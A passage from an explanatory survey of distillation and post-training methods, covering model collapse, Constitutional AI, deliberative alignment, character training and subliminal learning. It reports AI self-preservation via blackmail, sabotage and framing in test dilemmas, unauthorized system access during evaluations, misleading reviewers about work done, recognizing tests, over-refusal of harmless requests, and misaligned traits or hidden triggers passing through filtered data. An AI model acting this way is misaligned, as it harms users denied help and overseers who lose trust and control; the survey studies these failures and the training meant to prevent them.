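Xiaomi introduced this form of the method with MiMo-V2-Flash (*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, 2026). The developers first trained a general model with SFT, then trained specialists in areas such as math, coding and web search. The general model, now the student, answered prompts from every area, and the specialist for each area acted as the teacher and scored the answers. On AIME 2025, the student's score rose from 89.3 to 94.1, just above its teacher's 93.9. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, the student improved only from 42.5 to 45.4, while its teacher scored 51.7. Its creative writing score fell from 90.1 to 86.2, although the best available teacher for that area was an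 earlier version of the student.

By default, Xiaomi adds a second credit from ordinary RL, based on whether the whole answer was good:

$$A_t=\log\frac{q(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}+\alpha A_{\text{RL}}.$$

Where the student did better than its teachers, the RL credit may be the reason.

Ma and colleagues, many of them at Xiaomi, compared the method with its alternatives using a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and three specialists. The last column shows how much of the specialists' improvement the merged model kept, averaged over math, instruction following and software engineering. The average also includes a fifth test, IFEval.

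| Method | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | IFBench | SWE-bench Verified | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General model before merging | 45.4 | 54.5 | 42.7 | 35.8 | 0% |
| Specialist for each domain | 54.8 | 63.7 | 78.4 | 51.2 | 100% |
| On-policy distillation | 51.5 | 65.3 | 77.9 | 50.4 | 94% |
| One RL run on all domains | 52.7 | 63.8 | 75.0 | 48.8 | 88% |
| Adding up the specialists' parameter changes | 49.4 | 64.0 | 78.2 | 48.8 | 86% |
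| SFT on the specialists' text | 51.6 | 63.4 | 81.0 | 45.8 | 82% |
| RL on one domain after another | 48.5 | 61.9 | 77.1 | 47.8 | 78% |

SFT on the specialists' text was slightly better than on-policy distillation on one math test and clearly better on IFBench. SFT's low average comes mainly from software engineering, where an agent takes many steps and early mistakes affect all the later ones. This fits the theory that SFT students do worse because they must continue their own text. For short tasks, the table gives little reason to prefer on-policy distillation, which is more complicated.

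On-policy distillation also needed far fewer examples than the mixed RL run. It came close to the specialists after about 25,000 examples in instruction following and 30,000 in software engineering, whereas mixed RL took 150,000 to 180,000 in each domain.

Other labs soon used more teachers. DeepSeek gave each of DeepSeek-V4's specialists a weight, and Lambert and Timbers report that Nvidia updated Nemotron 3 Ultra's teachers before the second round. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 250-billion-parameter model trained with twelve teachers. Each prompt goes to only one of them, so adding teachers doesn't increase the computation needed for scoring. The developer must still decide which teacher handles a prompt that belongs to two domains, and *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists how to resolve such conflicts among the choices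 every design requires.

Microsoft kept SFT on specialists' traces for MAI-Thinking-1, which Lambert and Timbers consider closer to DeepSeek's R1 than to V4. The RL stage that followed may make up for some of what SFT on traces loses, since RL trains the student on its own answers.

### The student as its own teacher

The teacher can also be the student model itself, given more information. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trained Composer 2.5 by putting a hint about the desired behavior into the model's context and having the model score text it had written without the hint. Suppose a coding agent keeps calling a tool that doesn't exist. With the hint "the available tools are read, edit and run", the model gives the wrong tool name a very low probability, and that token gets a large penalty. After enough training, the model avoids the mistake without the hint.

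An earlier version of the model can also be the teacher. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, mixed with ordinary chat data, then used the original model to restore its ability to follow instructions:

| Model | Questions about the company | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
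| … then distilled from the original model | 41% | 83% |

The distillation prompts were unrelated to the company, yet the student kept its new knowledge and recovered most of what it had lost.

Self-distillation is riskier when the hint is the solution to the problem. *TeachBack* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes "thinking collapse", in which the student's answers become shorter and it stops exploring, checking and correcting its work. A model that can see the solution doesn't need to do those things, so it gives low probabilities to the student's attempts at them. Lee and colleagues found a similar problem when SFT data came from a teacher that had seen the answer.

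In Ji and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-1.7B, ordinary self-distillation with the solution lowered the math average from 53.2 to 52.4 and raised the logic puzzle average from 49.4 to 50.9. Their method shows the teacher only the last part of the solution, presents it as optional notes, and asks for a full solution from the beginning. The student then trains on preference pairs that favor the teacher's answers. The model is also trained, with the notes in its prompt, to favor the student's answers, which keeps the teacher's reasoning close to what the student could do. This method raised the math average by 4.3 points and the logic average by 6.1 over the original model. The pairs aren't checked for correctness, and the researchers acknowledge that favoring the student's answers can reinforce its errors.

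### Repeated rounds on a model's own answers

A developer can also train a model on its own answers, without a teacher. The model answers a set of prompts, a filter keeps the good answers, and SFT on those answers produces a new model. The process then repeats with the new model, as in Llama 3's six rounds.

Even one round of training on its own unfiltered answers can harm a model. Thinking Machines had Qwen3-32B answer a large set of chat prompts, then trained it on those answers unedited. Its ability to follow instructions declined at every useful learning rate, even though data from the model's own distribution should, on average, leave it unchanged. Thinking Machines' explanation is that each batch differs slightly from that distribution by chance, so training on it changes the model a little, and the remaining data no longer matches what the model would write. On-policy distillation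 avoids this drift because the student keeps writing new answers and the teacher stays the same.

Over many rounds, chance differences reduce variety. The simplest example replaces the language model with a normal distribution. Fit it to $n$ samples, draw $n$ new samples from the fitted distribution, and repeat. The usual estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample mean, and its expected value is

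$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma^2]=\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)\sigma^2,$$

because the samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one. With 100 samples, each round multiplies the expected variance by 0.99. After 100 rounds, $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, remains. A few lucky runs raise that average, and half of all runs end with less than about 13%. Correcting the estimate by dividing by $n-1$ keeps the average constant, but the variance still falls to about 36% or less in half of the runs.

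Rare outputs disappear first. A type of answer that makes up 1% of a model's output has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100. If the next model learns only from a sample without it, that type of answer is permanently lost. Average scores can stay the same or rise while this happens, so the early stage is hard to notice.

### Model collapse and the replies to it

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) called this degradation model collapse and showed it in language models by training successive models on text written by their predecessors. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with different-colored tails.

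Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that this experiment discards the old data in every round, while developers usually add new data to what they have. When they kept the original data and all later generations, the models did not collapse. The normal distribution shows why. If each round adds 100 samples and refits the distribution to all of them, round $t$ multiplies the expected variance by

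$$1-\frac{1}{100\,t^2}$$

instead of by 0.99. The losses shrink so quickly that about 98.4% of the variance remains however many rounds follow. By round 100, the real data makes up only 1% of the total, but by then each new batch has very little influence.

The two results are compatible, since they describe different ways of handling data. The practical question is how much original data a loop needs. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, write the training data in round $t$ as

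$$\mathcal{D}_t=(1-\lambda_t)\,\mathcal{D}_0+\lambda_t\,p_t,$$

where $\mathcal{D}_0$ is the human data, $p_t$ is the current model's output and $\lambda_t$ is the model's share. With no human data at all, the model eventually produces a single output. A mixed loop stays stable as long as $\lambda_t$ remains below a limit that depends on the task. Their review also warns that even a small share of model-written data can cause collapse, which is hard to reconcile with Gerstgrasser and colleagues' results unless the data replaces human text.

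According to Xie and Hu, a low temperature, tight top-p or top-k limits, and few candidates speed up the loss of variety because they remove unusual outputs before training. They recommend watching for fewer distinct word sequences, falling entropy, and declining scores on rare topics.

### What a filter changes

Most research on model collapse uses unfiltered text, but post-training pipelines usually filter it. A correctness check adds information from outside the model, so the model can improve over repeated rounds, but the check doesn't stop it from losing variety. Suppose a model solves a problem by two valid methods, and each round trains on four correct solutions. If the next model copies the proportions in that sample, the chance that two of its solutions use different methods falls by a quarter per round on average. After five rounds, the chance is 24% of what it was at the start.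 Real models lose variety more slowly because they also learn from other problems.

Choosing the highest-scoring answer changes the model much faster. If the student learns the selected distribution exactly, two rounds of picking the best of four have the same effect as picking the best of sixteen once, and every further round multiplies the number by four. The last column applies this to the earlier example of a flaw that the judge always rewards and that one answer in a hundred has at first:

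| Round | Equivalent single selection | Answers with the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best of 4 | 4% |
| 2 | Best of 16 | 15% |
| 3 | Best of 64 | 47% |
| 4 | Best of 256 | 92% |
| 5 | Best of 1,024 | Over 99.9% |

A developer who inspects the data only in the first round would see the flaw in one answer out of 25. Checking a new sample in every round, preferably with a different judge, gives a much better chance of catching it. Using the original model's answers for part of each dataset also slows the process.

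Effects are smaller in real pipelines, partly because developers run few rounds. After RL, Alibaba had Qwen3-32B answer reasoning prompts from earlier in its training, filtered the answers, and trained the model on them together with new data for answering without reasoning. The model's AIME 2024 score fell from 83.8 to 81.9 and its LiveCodeBench score from 68.4 to 67.2, while its knowledge scores barely changed. Alibaba suspects that the broader training data weakened the model's specialized skills, so the losses may not come from training on its own answers.

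Xiaomi suggests a longer cycle in which the merged student goes back into specialized RL to become the next set of teachers. Nemotron 3 Ultra's two rounds are a short version of this cycle. RL tests new answers against the task in every round, so the cycle gets more outside information than one that only reuses its own text. But two rounds, or Llama 3's six, are too few to show whether variety would last through dozens of rounds.

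## Pipelines that teach values and conduct

Developers also use teacher-written data to shape a model's conduct, such as which requests it declines and whether it cheats to finish a task. Such behavior seldom has a reference answer, so developers write principles and have a model apply them.

### Context distillation

To teach principles, developers often put them in the teacher's system prompt and delete the prompt before training, which researchers call context distillation. For principles $c$, a request $x$ and the teacher's answer $y$, with $q$ for the teacher's probabilities and $p$ for the student's, the loss is

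$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q(\cdot\mid c,\,x)}\big[\log p(y\mid x)\big].$$

The loss is lowest when the student's answers match those the teacher gives when shown the principles. Because the student is never shown which principles applied, it learns an average of the teacher's behavior across them. If the teacher declines a request 90% of the time under one principle and 50% under another, a student trained equally on both will decline about 70% of the time.

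An example teaches a principle only if the principle changes the answer. An instruction to be honest won't change the teacher's answer to "What do 12 pens cost?" Developers therefore need prompts where the principles affect the answer, such as requests for harmful help or questions about ethical dilemmas.

A judge often scores the answers against the same principles. This catches answers where the teacher failed to apply a principle, but not those where the teacher and judge misapply it in the same way.

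### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, trained an assistant at Anthropic to handle harmful requests without human labels of harm. They started with a model trained only for helpfulness, using human feedback. It answered 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. People had written 42,496 of these prompts, and a model had written the rest.

The model then criticized and revised each answer four times, each time following one of 16 principles picked at random. In one example, the model recommended an app for hacking into a neighbor's wifi, criticized this as an invasion of privacy, and rewrote the answer to advise against it. The researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model on all the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers. The first revision usually removed most of the harm. Large models did about as well when they skipped the critique,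 and their critiques were often inaccurate or overstated.

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a language model judged which better followed a randomly chosen principle. The researchers used the judge's probabilities as labels. They trained a reward model on these comparisons and on 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, then used it to train the fine-tuned model with RL.

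When the judge reasoned before choosing, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0% or 100%, and the final model's answers became extreme. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% worked better. A reward model that fits a 99% preference gives the two answers rewards that differ by $\log(0.99/0.01)\approx4.6$, while one that fits a 60% preference gives them rewards that differ by only 0.4. The limit therefore reduces how much reward the model can gain from an extreme answer during RL.

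Crowdworkers compared the resulting models in conversation. After SFT alone, the model was more harmful than one trained on human labels of harm. After RL, it was less harmful than that model and almost never gave evasive answers. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because the researchers told these crowdworkers to prefer explanations to evasion, while the older human labels had probably rewarded evasion. Too much RL made the model harsh or led it to add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

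Bai and colleagues had used plain context distillation in earlier work. They dropped it because RL improved the models so much more.

### Deliberative alignment

Constitutional AI uses the principles to produce answers and labels, but the text of the principles never appears in the student's training data. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the student the principles as well. OpenAI used it for o1 and its other early reasoning models:

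1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. The model receives a prompt related to safety, along with the part of OpenAI's policy that covers that type of request. It writes a reasoning trace that refers to the policy, then an answer.
3. A reward model with access to the policy filters the results.
4. OpenAI deletes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the reasoning traces and answers.
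5. RL follows, with the same reward model supplying the score.

The trained model can then recall the policy without having it in the prompt. In OpenAI's example, a user sends a coded message asking for a payment method that the police can't trace. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the message and recalls that the policy forbids helping people evade the law. It then refuses.

OpenAI compared o1 with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, and on harmless requests that sound dangerous. Safety training often improves results on one and worsens them on the other, but o1 improved on both. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the policy text, because the other three models didn't reason before answering and differed from o1 in many other ways.

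### Open Character Training

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published the first open pipeline for giving an assistant a particular character. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of eleven characters, including a humorous one, a loving one and one that hides malice in its advice. One statement for the humorous character begins "I am not afraid to gently tease".

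The teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, answered a set of prompts with the statements in its context, and the student answered the same prompts without them. DPO then trained the student to prefer the teacher's answers to its own, without a judge filtering the pairs. The students were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

In the second stage, each student wrote about its new character. It answered 10,000 prompts, such as a request for a long biography of itself, and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. SFT on these 12,000 texts was meant to fill in details of the character that the original statements left out.

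To test how firmly the character held, the researchers had the original model answer a question and then asked the trained model to "Tell me more". A classifier guessed which of the eleven characters had written the second answer. Its accuracy, as an F1 score where 1 is perfect, was:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO, then SFT on the student's own texts | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

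The second stage clearly helped, but the researchers didn't compare it with the same amount of additional training on other in-character text. The content of the self-descriptions may therefore matter less than the extra training.

Maiya and colleagues conclude that the training doesn't reduce general ability, except with the malicious character, whose statements call for misleading advice. But in their results, Qwen's TruthfulQA score fell from 54.7 to 47.9 with a character meant to tell hard truths and to 47.4 with the loving one. Its scores on most other tests held steady or rose.

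The researchers say the change is more in manner than in content. In their example, several versions of Llama decline to say where to buy steroids, but one is sarcastic and another gentle. The same pipeline also produced the malicious character, so whether it makes a model better or worse depends on the statements used.

### Teaching Claude Why

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026) tested whether such training changes what a model does as well as how it talks. Earlier Claude models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model working as an email agent learns that the manager who plans to shut it down is having an affair, which it could use as blackmail. Two others tempt the model to sabotage a competitor's research or frame someone for a crime. Across the three, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time.

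The researchers first had Claude respond to thousands of similar dilemmas, used a judge to remove every response in which it misbehaved, and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on the rest. Its rate of misbehavior fell only to 15%. They then added system prompt instructions to think carefully about its role and to oppose deception, and Claude explained its ethical reasons more often. Training on those responses without the instructions, a method called context distillation, reduced the rate to about 3%.

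Their most efficient dataset contained no dilemmas for the model itself. Instead, users asked for advice about their own. In one example, a security engineer for a power grid wants automated defenses to act more often without human approval. Claude declines to choose a threshold and suggests that the engineer's colleagues work through specific scenarios. The pipeline had six steps:

1. Divide Anthropic's constitution, its written account of how Claude should think and act, into short sections.
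2. Have Claude invent situations in which a user needs help with a hard problem.
3. Have it draft the user's message.
4. Have it review and improve the message.
5. Have it answer with a system prompt that encourages it to follow the constitution.
6. Have it rewrite the answer with the relevant section of the constitution in view.

Training on the result reduced the rate to about 1%. The rate was 2% without step 4, a difference within the margin of error, and 19% without step 6. So the system prompt alone did little here, although it had worked well on the dilemmas. The researchers used Sonnet 4 as the teacher because the larger Opus 4 was more prone to the behavior they wanted to remove.

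A different approach trained the base model on documents before any chat training. Claude wrote blog posts, podcast transcripts and other texts about the constitution, along with stories about AI characters who act well. To keep the documents varied, it listed about a hundred types, then split them into several thousand subtypes. When the researchers turned the same content into questions and answers, the model recalled it less accurately. They think this is because models mostly learn facts from documents and learn how to use those facts from chat.

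### What carried over to new situations

The first four rows below show Sonnet 4's average over the three dilemmas. The last two show only blackmail, in models trained from a base model with little other safety training, so their rates started much higher.

| Training data | Tokens | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas like the test, good actions only | 30 million | 22% | 15% |
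| The same, with instructions about ethics | 30 million | 22% | 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million | 22% | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | 22% | 1% |
| Documents, including some stories | 300 million | over 60% | 25% |
| Documents with an emphasis on stories | – | 65% | 19% |

The methods' results differed more outside these tests. Kutasov and colleagues ran an automated audit covering many other kinds of misbehavior. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehavior in the audit, even with the large dataset, while the much smaller advice dataset produced the best result. The released models showed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

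Documents also improved the audit scores, and the improvement lasted through RL. Adding 12,000 stories, many about ordinary difficult conversations, cut misbehavior by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers wrote these stories to show good mental health, but they acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AI might work as well.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports much weaker effects from training on documents. A model trained on texts about well-behaved AI scored about the same on realistic chat and agent tests as one trained on texts about misbehaving AI. The texts about misbehaving AI worsened results on tests that resembled them, but this effect tended to disappear after training for reasoning.

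The type of later training may explain part of the conflict. Anthropic's RL runs targeted harmful behavior and could reinforce what the documents taught, whereas training for reasoning doesn't target such behavior. The documents and models also differed. A developer who plans a lot of RL on math and code can't assume that the benefit of the documents will last.

Lindsey (2026) gave a more pessimistic view from within Anthropic in the December *Interpretability team priorities update*, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues' results partly support this, since their most direct method was also the narrowest. They found the better methods by trying many versions of the data and checking each against the three dilemmas, which favors datasets that happen to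 suit those dilemmas. The audit is a fairer test, but it also covers a limited set of situations.

Removing bad examples is a weak way to change conduct in other models too. In SFT experiments at Google DeepMind, Engels and Nanda (*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, 2026) found that removing certain small sets of prompts did not stop blackmail, but having a different teacher answer the same prompts did.

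### What distillation does to refusals

Most distillation is meant to teach skills, and it can weaken a student's existing tendency to refuse harmful requests even when the data is harmless, as happened to the OpenThoughts student. Using a teacher trained for safety doesn't prevent this. DeepSeek trained R1 with a separate reward model for safety, based on 106,000 labeled prompts, but *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) notes that no such training is documented for the smaller models DeepSeek distilled from it. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that one of them, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, complied with 44% of harmful requests in its tests. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) found that simple distillation for reasoning systematically made models less safe, whether or not they reasoned before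 answering.

The student may still recognize a harmful request. The study that reported the 44% figure tested this with a probe, a small classifier that separates harmful from harmless requests using the model's internal vectors. In all 15 models made by fine-tuning the Llama model on several harmless datasets, the probe separated the two groups at the last token of the request as well as it had before fine-tuning.

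At the position where the model starts its response, the separation shrank to 60–70% of its original size after training on general instructions and to 80–89% after training on GSM8K's math problems. It barely changed after training on medical questions. This suggests the model still detects harm but uses less of that information in its answer. The researchers could not compare refusal rates directly, because training on general instructions also made this model almost stop reasoning.

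Adding safety examples afterwards restores many refusals, but it can also make the student refuse harmless requests. In one such dataset, STAR-1, a large teacher writes reasoning guided by safety policies, and a judge picks the best 1,000 examples. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested a 7B distilled Qwen model before and after training on STAR-1. The model became better at refusing harmful goals that it had to piece together from fragments, but its refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.6% to 36.4%. With another method, SafePath, they rose to 41.2%.

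Letting the student write the safety examples itself may do less damage to its reasoning. *ThinkSafe* (2026) compares this approach with STAR-1 on the 8B Llama model. The safety score is the average of the harmful-answer rates on three tests and the needless-refusal rate on a fourth, so lower is better. STAR-1 had the better safety score, 13.6 against 19.1 for the student's own examples, but lower accuracy on reasoning tests, 64.5% against 67.6%. This fits Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that a student forgets less when the training text is close to what it would write.

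The crudest repair pairs every harmful prompt with a refusal and the same short reasoning. In the *ThinkSafe* tests, a small Qwen model trained this way refused 83.6% of harmless requests. A developer therefore has to measure both how often a model answers harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones, since a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on the first measure.

### Does the student only sound principled?

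If the judge shares the teacher's blind spots, a student might learn to write answers that sound principled to the judge without behaving any better. This is a risk in Open Character Training because GLM 4.5 Air wrote the training answers and also judged some of the results. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation may be circular and recommend using human raters and other judges.

Kutasov and colleagues encountered a blind spot of this kind in the reward model from Anthropic's usual RL training. When they used it to select responses to dilemmas, the student improved less than when they used the simple check for misbehavior. They believe that the reward model, like Claude itself, was poor at identifying the right behavior in such situations.

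Their main results are harder to explain as a change of tone, because the tests count actions, such as blackmailing the manager. The advice data also contained no examples of an AI facing such a choice, so the student couldn't simply copy the right action.

A model can still act well because it recognizes a test. According to *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on interpretability research, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests, but it recognized that it was being tested. It is one of the models Anthropic trained on similar dilemmas, which may have made the tests easier to recognize.

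Audits with long, varied conversations are harder to prepare for. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and in Petri, an automated multi-turn audit. Anthropic cautions that such audits are only proxies for real misbehavior and that nobody tested whether the gains survive extensive RL on other tasks.

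A model that reviews another model's work can also believe a false account of it. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes write-ups that convinced AI reviewers that a model had done work it had not done. This occasionally happened even when the reviewer was told to look for that exact kind of cheating. A reviewer is less likely to be misled if it checks the model's files and actions than if it reads the model's summary.

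The least reassuring evidence comes from models' conduct outside planned tests. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported unauthorized actions by Claude Mythos 5. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

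The models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, so the incidents don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use. But Anthropic had applied the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model since Opus 4.5, so Mythos 5 had probably received such training. Training on ethical explanations could also miss motivated reasoning, because a model that argues well about principles can use the same skill to excuse breaking them.

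## Traits that pass through filtered data

A student can also acquire unintended traits from data that never mentions them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a teacher with a preference for owls can pass that preference to a student through lists of numbers. They published the result as a preprint in July 2025 and in *Nature* in April 2026.

### The owl experiment

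The basic experiment had four steps:

1. The researchers gave a copy of GPT-4.1, the teacher, a system prompt that said it loved owls.
2. The teacher continued short number sequences, such as "285, 574, 384".
3. A program removed every answer that contained anything except numbers in the required format.
4. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 on the remaining answers, without the owl prompt.

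According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students named their teacher's favorite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favorite. The second group is the right comparison because fine-tuning on neutral data can also change how often a model names an animal. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues found both increases and decreases (*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, 2026).

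Preferences also passed through computer code and reasoning about math problems. Misalignment passed to students as well. In one test, a misaligned teacher wrote number sequences, and the researchers removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666. The students still gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. In another test, the researchers kept only reasoning that reached the correct answer and looked harmless. Students of the misaligned teacher became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not. A correctness check can't remove such a trait, because correct answers can also transmit it.

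Cloud and colleagues looked for the trait in the data by reading many examples and by having language models classify them. Neither method detected it reliably. Cloud told Hasson of *Scientific American* that even the model that wrote the numbers can't pick out the ones linked to a trait better than chance.

The trait usually passed only between models with the same base. Numbers generated by a GPT-4.1 nano teacher passed the trait to a GPT-4.1 nano student but not to a Qwen2.5 student. The trait did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. Qwen2.5 should also have been able to learn a general code for "owl", so the numbers probably didn't contain one.

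### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also prove that if a student and teacher start from the same parameters, one small enough gradient step on any of the teacher's outputs moves the student toward the teacher.

The argument is short if training minimizes the squared difference between the two models' outputs. Let $\Delta_T$ be the small change that turned the base model into the teacher, and let the matrix $J$ describe how the outputs on some prompt respond to each parameter. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the student by

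$$\Delta_S=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

Whatever the prompt is about, the product is positive unless the two models already give the same outputs on it, so the student's change points at least partly in the same direction as the teacher's.

Even when a student is guaranteed to move toward the teacher overall, it can move away from the teacher on a particular trait. Suppose a model has two parameters, the teacher's change is (3, 1), and the output on number prompts is the first parameter minus the second. The teacher's output is then higher by 2, and training on it moves the student in the direction (2, −2). The dot product of this direction with (3, 1) is 4, which is positive, so a small step brings the student closer to the teacher overall. But the second parameter moves the wrong way, so a trait that depended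 only on that parameter would become weaker.

The theorem therefore doesn't predict which traits will pass or how strongly. It covers one small step, while fine-tuning takes many, and it assumes that the student sees the teacher's full outputs instead of filtered samples. It also doesn't directly cover the owl experiment, because a teacher with a system prompt has the same parameters as the student, so $\Delta_T$ is zero. It guarantees nothing for models with different starting points, since the same parameter change can have unrelated effects in them.

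The effect also occurs outside language models. Cloud and colleagues trained a small network that could recognize handwritten digits, although its training included no images of digits and none of the teacher's scores for the digit classes. Hinton and colleagues' student recognized 3s, which were missing from its training data, but it had been trained on other digits.

### Competing accounts of the mechanism

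Zur, Loftus and colleagues attribute this transfer to token entanglement in *It's Owl in the Numbers*. In their example, raising a model's probability of writing "owl" also raises its probability of writing "087". A teacher that prefers owls would then write "087" slightly more often, and a student that learns to write "087" would become more likely to say "owl".

Entanglement seems to be only part of the explanation. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that it contributes to transfer through number sequences but is not its main cause. Schrodi and colleagues found that traits still passed when they trained only on tokens that were not entangled. They point instead to divergence tokens, which occur where teachers with different preferences would write different tokens. For example, a teacher that prefers owls might continue a sequence with 087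 where one that prefers cats would write 533. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), leaving these tokens out of training eliminated the effect.

Divergence tokens show where the signal is, but not how a few unusual numbers turn into a preference for owls. In June 2026, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, proposed an answer. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's internal activations to change its behavior. Blank and colleagues calculated one for the teacher by averaging the difference between its activations with the trait prompt and with a neutral prompt. They calculated another for the student from its activations before and after fine-tuning. The two vectors became more alike as training went on. The researchers then removed and added each one:

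| Vector | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's | Remove it while the teacher writes, but keep the trait prompt | Students acquire almost none of the trait |
| Teacher's | Add it while the teacher writes, without the trait prompt | Students acquire the trait |
| Student's | Remove it from the trained student | Over half of the trait disappears |
| Student's | Add it to the untrained model | The model shows the trait much more often |

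This account also helps explain why some traits don't pass. Across 16 animals, the better a vector worked when added directly to a model, the more strongly students tended to acquire the matching preference (a correlation of 0.75). For four animals, adding the vector had no effect, and students didn't acquire the preference.

A steering vector has obvious effects, such as mentions of owls, and arbitrary ones, such as a slight preference for certain numbers. Filters remove the obvious effects but leave the arbitrary ones. The arbitrary effects differ between models, which would explain why a student built on a different base model learns nothing from them.

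The theorem concerns plain gradient descent, but in Blank and colleagues' language model tests, plain gradient descent did not pass on the preference, even when it fitted the data about as well as Adam, an optimizer that scales each parameter's updates separately. They attribute this to a few parameters with very large gradients that drown out the weak signal. They also mention concurrent work that got plain gradient descent to work with careful tuning, but they could not reproduce that result.

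### Skills and hidden triggers

A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Subliminal Learning* guessed that the effect could strengthen tendencies a student already had, but not teach it anything new. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested harder cases with Qwen models:

| Teacher's trait | Data for the student | Untrained model | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
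| Counts letters accurately | Answers to ordinary requests | 27.3% | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| Predicts the outputs of a small random network ($R^2$) | Word lists and answers to ordinary requests | – | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Answers in French if the prompt has a female name | Number sequences | – | 23.5% | 95.5% |
| Tries to cheat at chess | Number sequences | 10.9% | 58.3% | Nearly 100% |

The random network is the best test of a new skill because it could not have been in any model's pretraining data. A simple linear formula reaches an $R^2$ of 0.27, meaning that its predictions explain 27% of the variation in the outputs. The student scored higher, although it was given no examples of the task.

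A single steering vector doesn't fully explain this result. Dubiński and colleagues trained one directly on the task, and it matched the student on ordinary test inputs. When they shifted every input by half a unit, the vector's score fell from 0.39 to 0.11, while the student's fell only from 0.38 to 0.29.

Most of these students learned from the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position. The random network student scored zero when trained on text alone. The French habit passed through text, but that took 4.5 million number sequences instead of 90,000, and the rate peaked at 17%. Only letter counting passed easily through ordinary text.

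Probabilities can also reveal a trait that a filter has removed from the text. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), a teacher put words for its favorite animal among its ten most likely tokens over a hundred times as often as the base model did, even where the text was about something else. Leaving animal words out of the loss sharply reduced the transfer of this preference to the student but didn't eliminate it. A developer who uses on-policy distillation therefore can't remove such a trait by filtering the text.

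### When the effect disappears

Nief and colleagues call subliminal learning a fragile artifact of LoRA, the method that trains a small correction to each matrix. They trained Qwen students on numbers generated by a teacher that preferred wolves. The students mentioned wolves in 1% of their answers with a LoRA rank of 2, 50% with rank 32, and 10% with rank 512, compared with 9% for the untrained model. The effect vanished when they trained all the parameters. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer in three models when they trained all the parameters.

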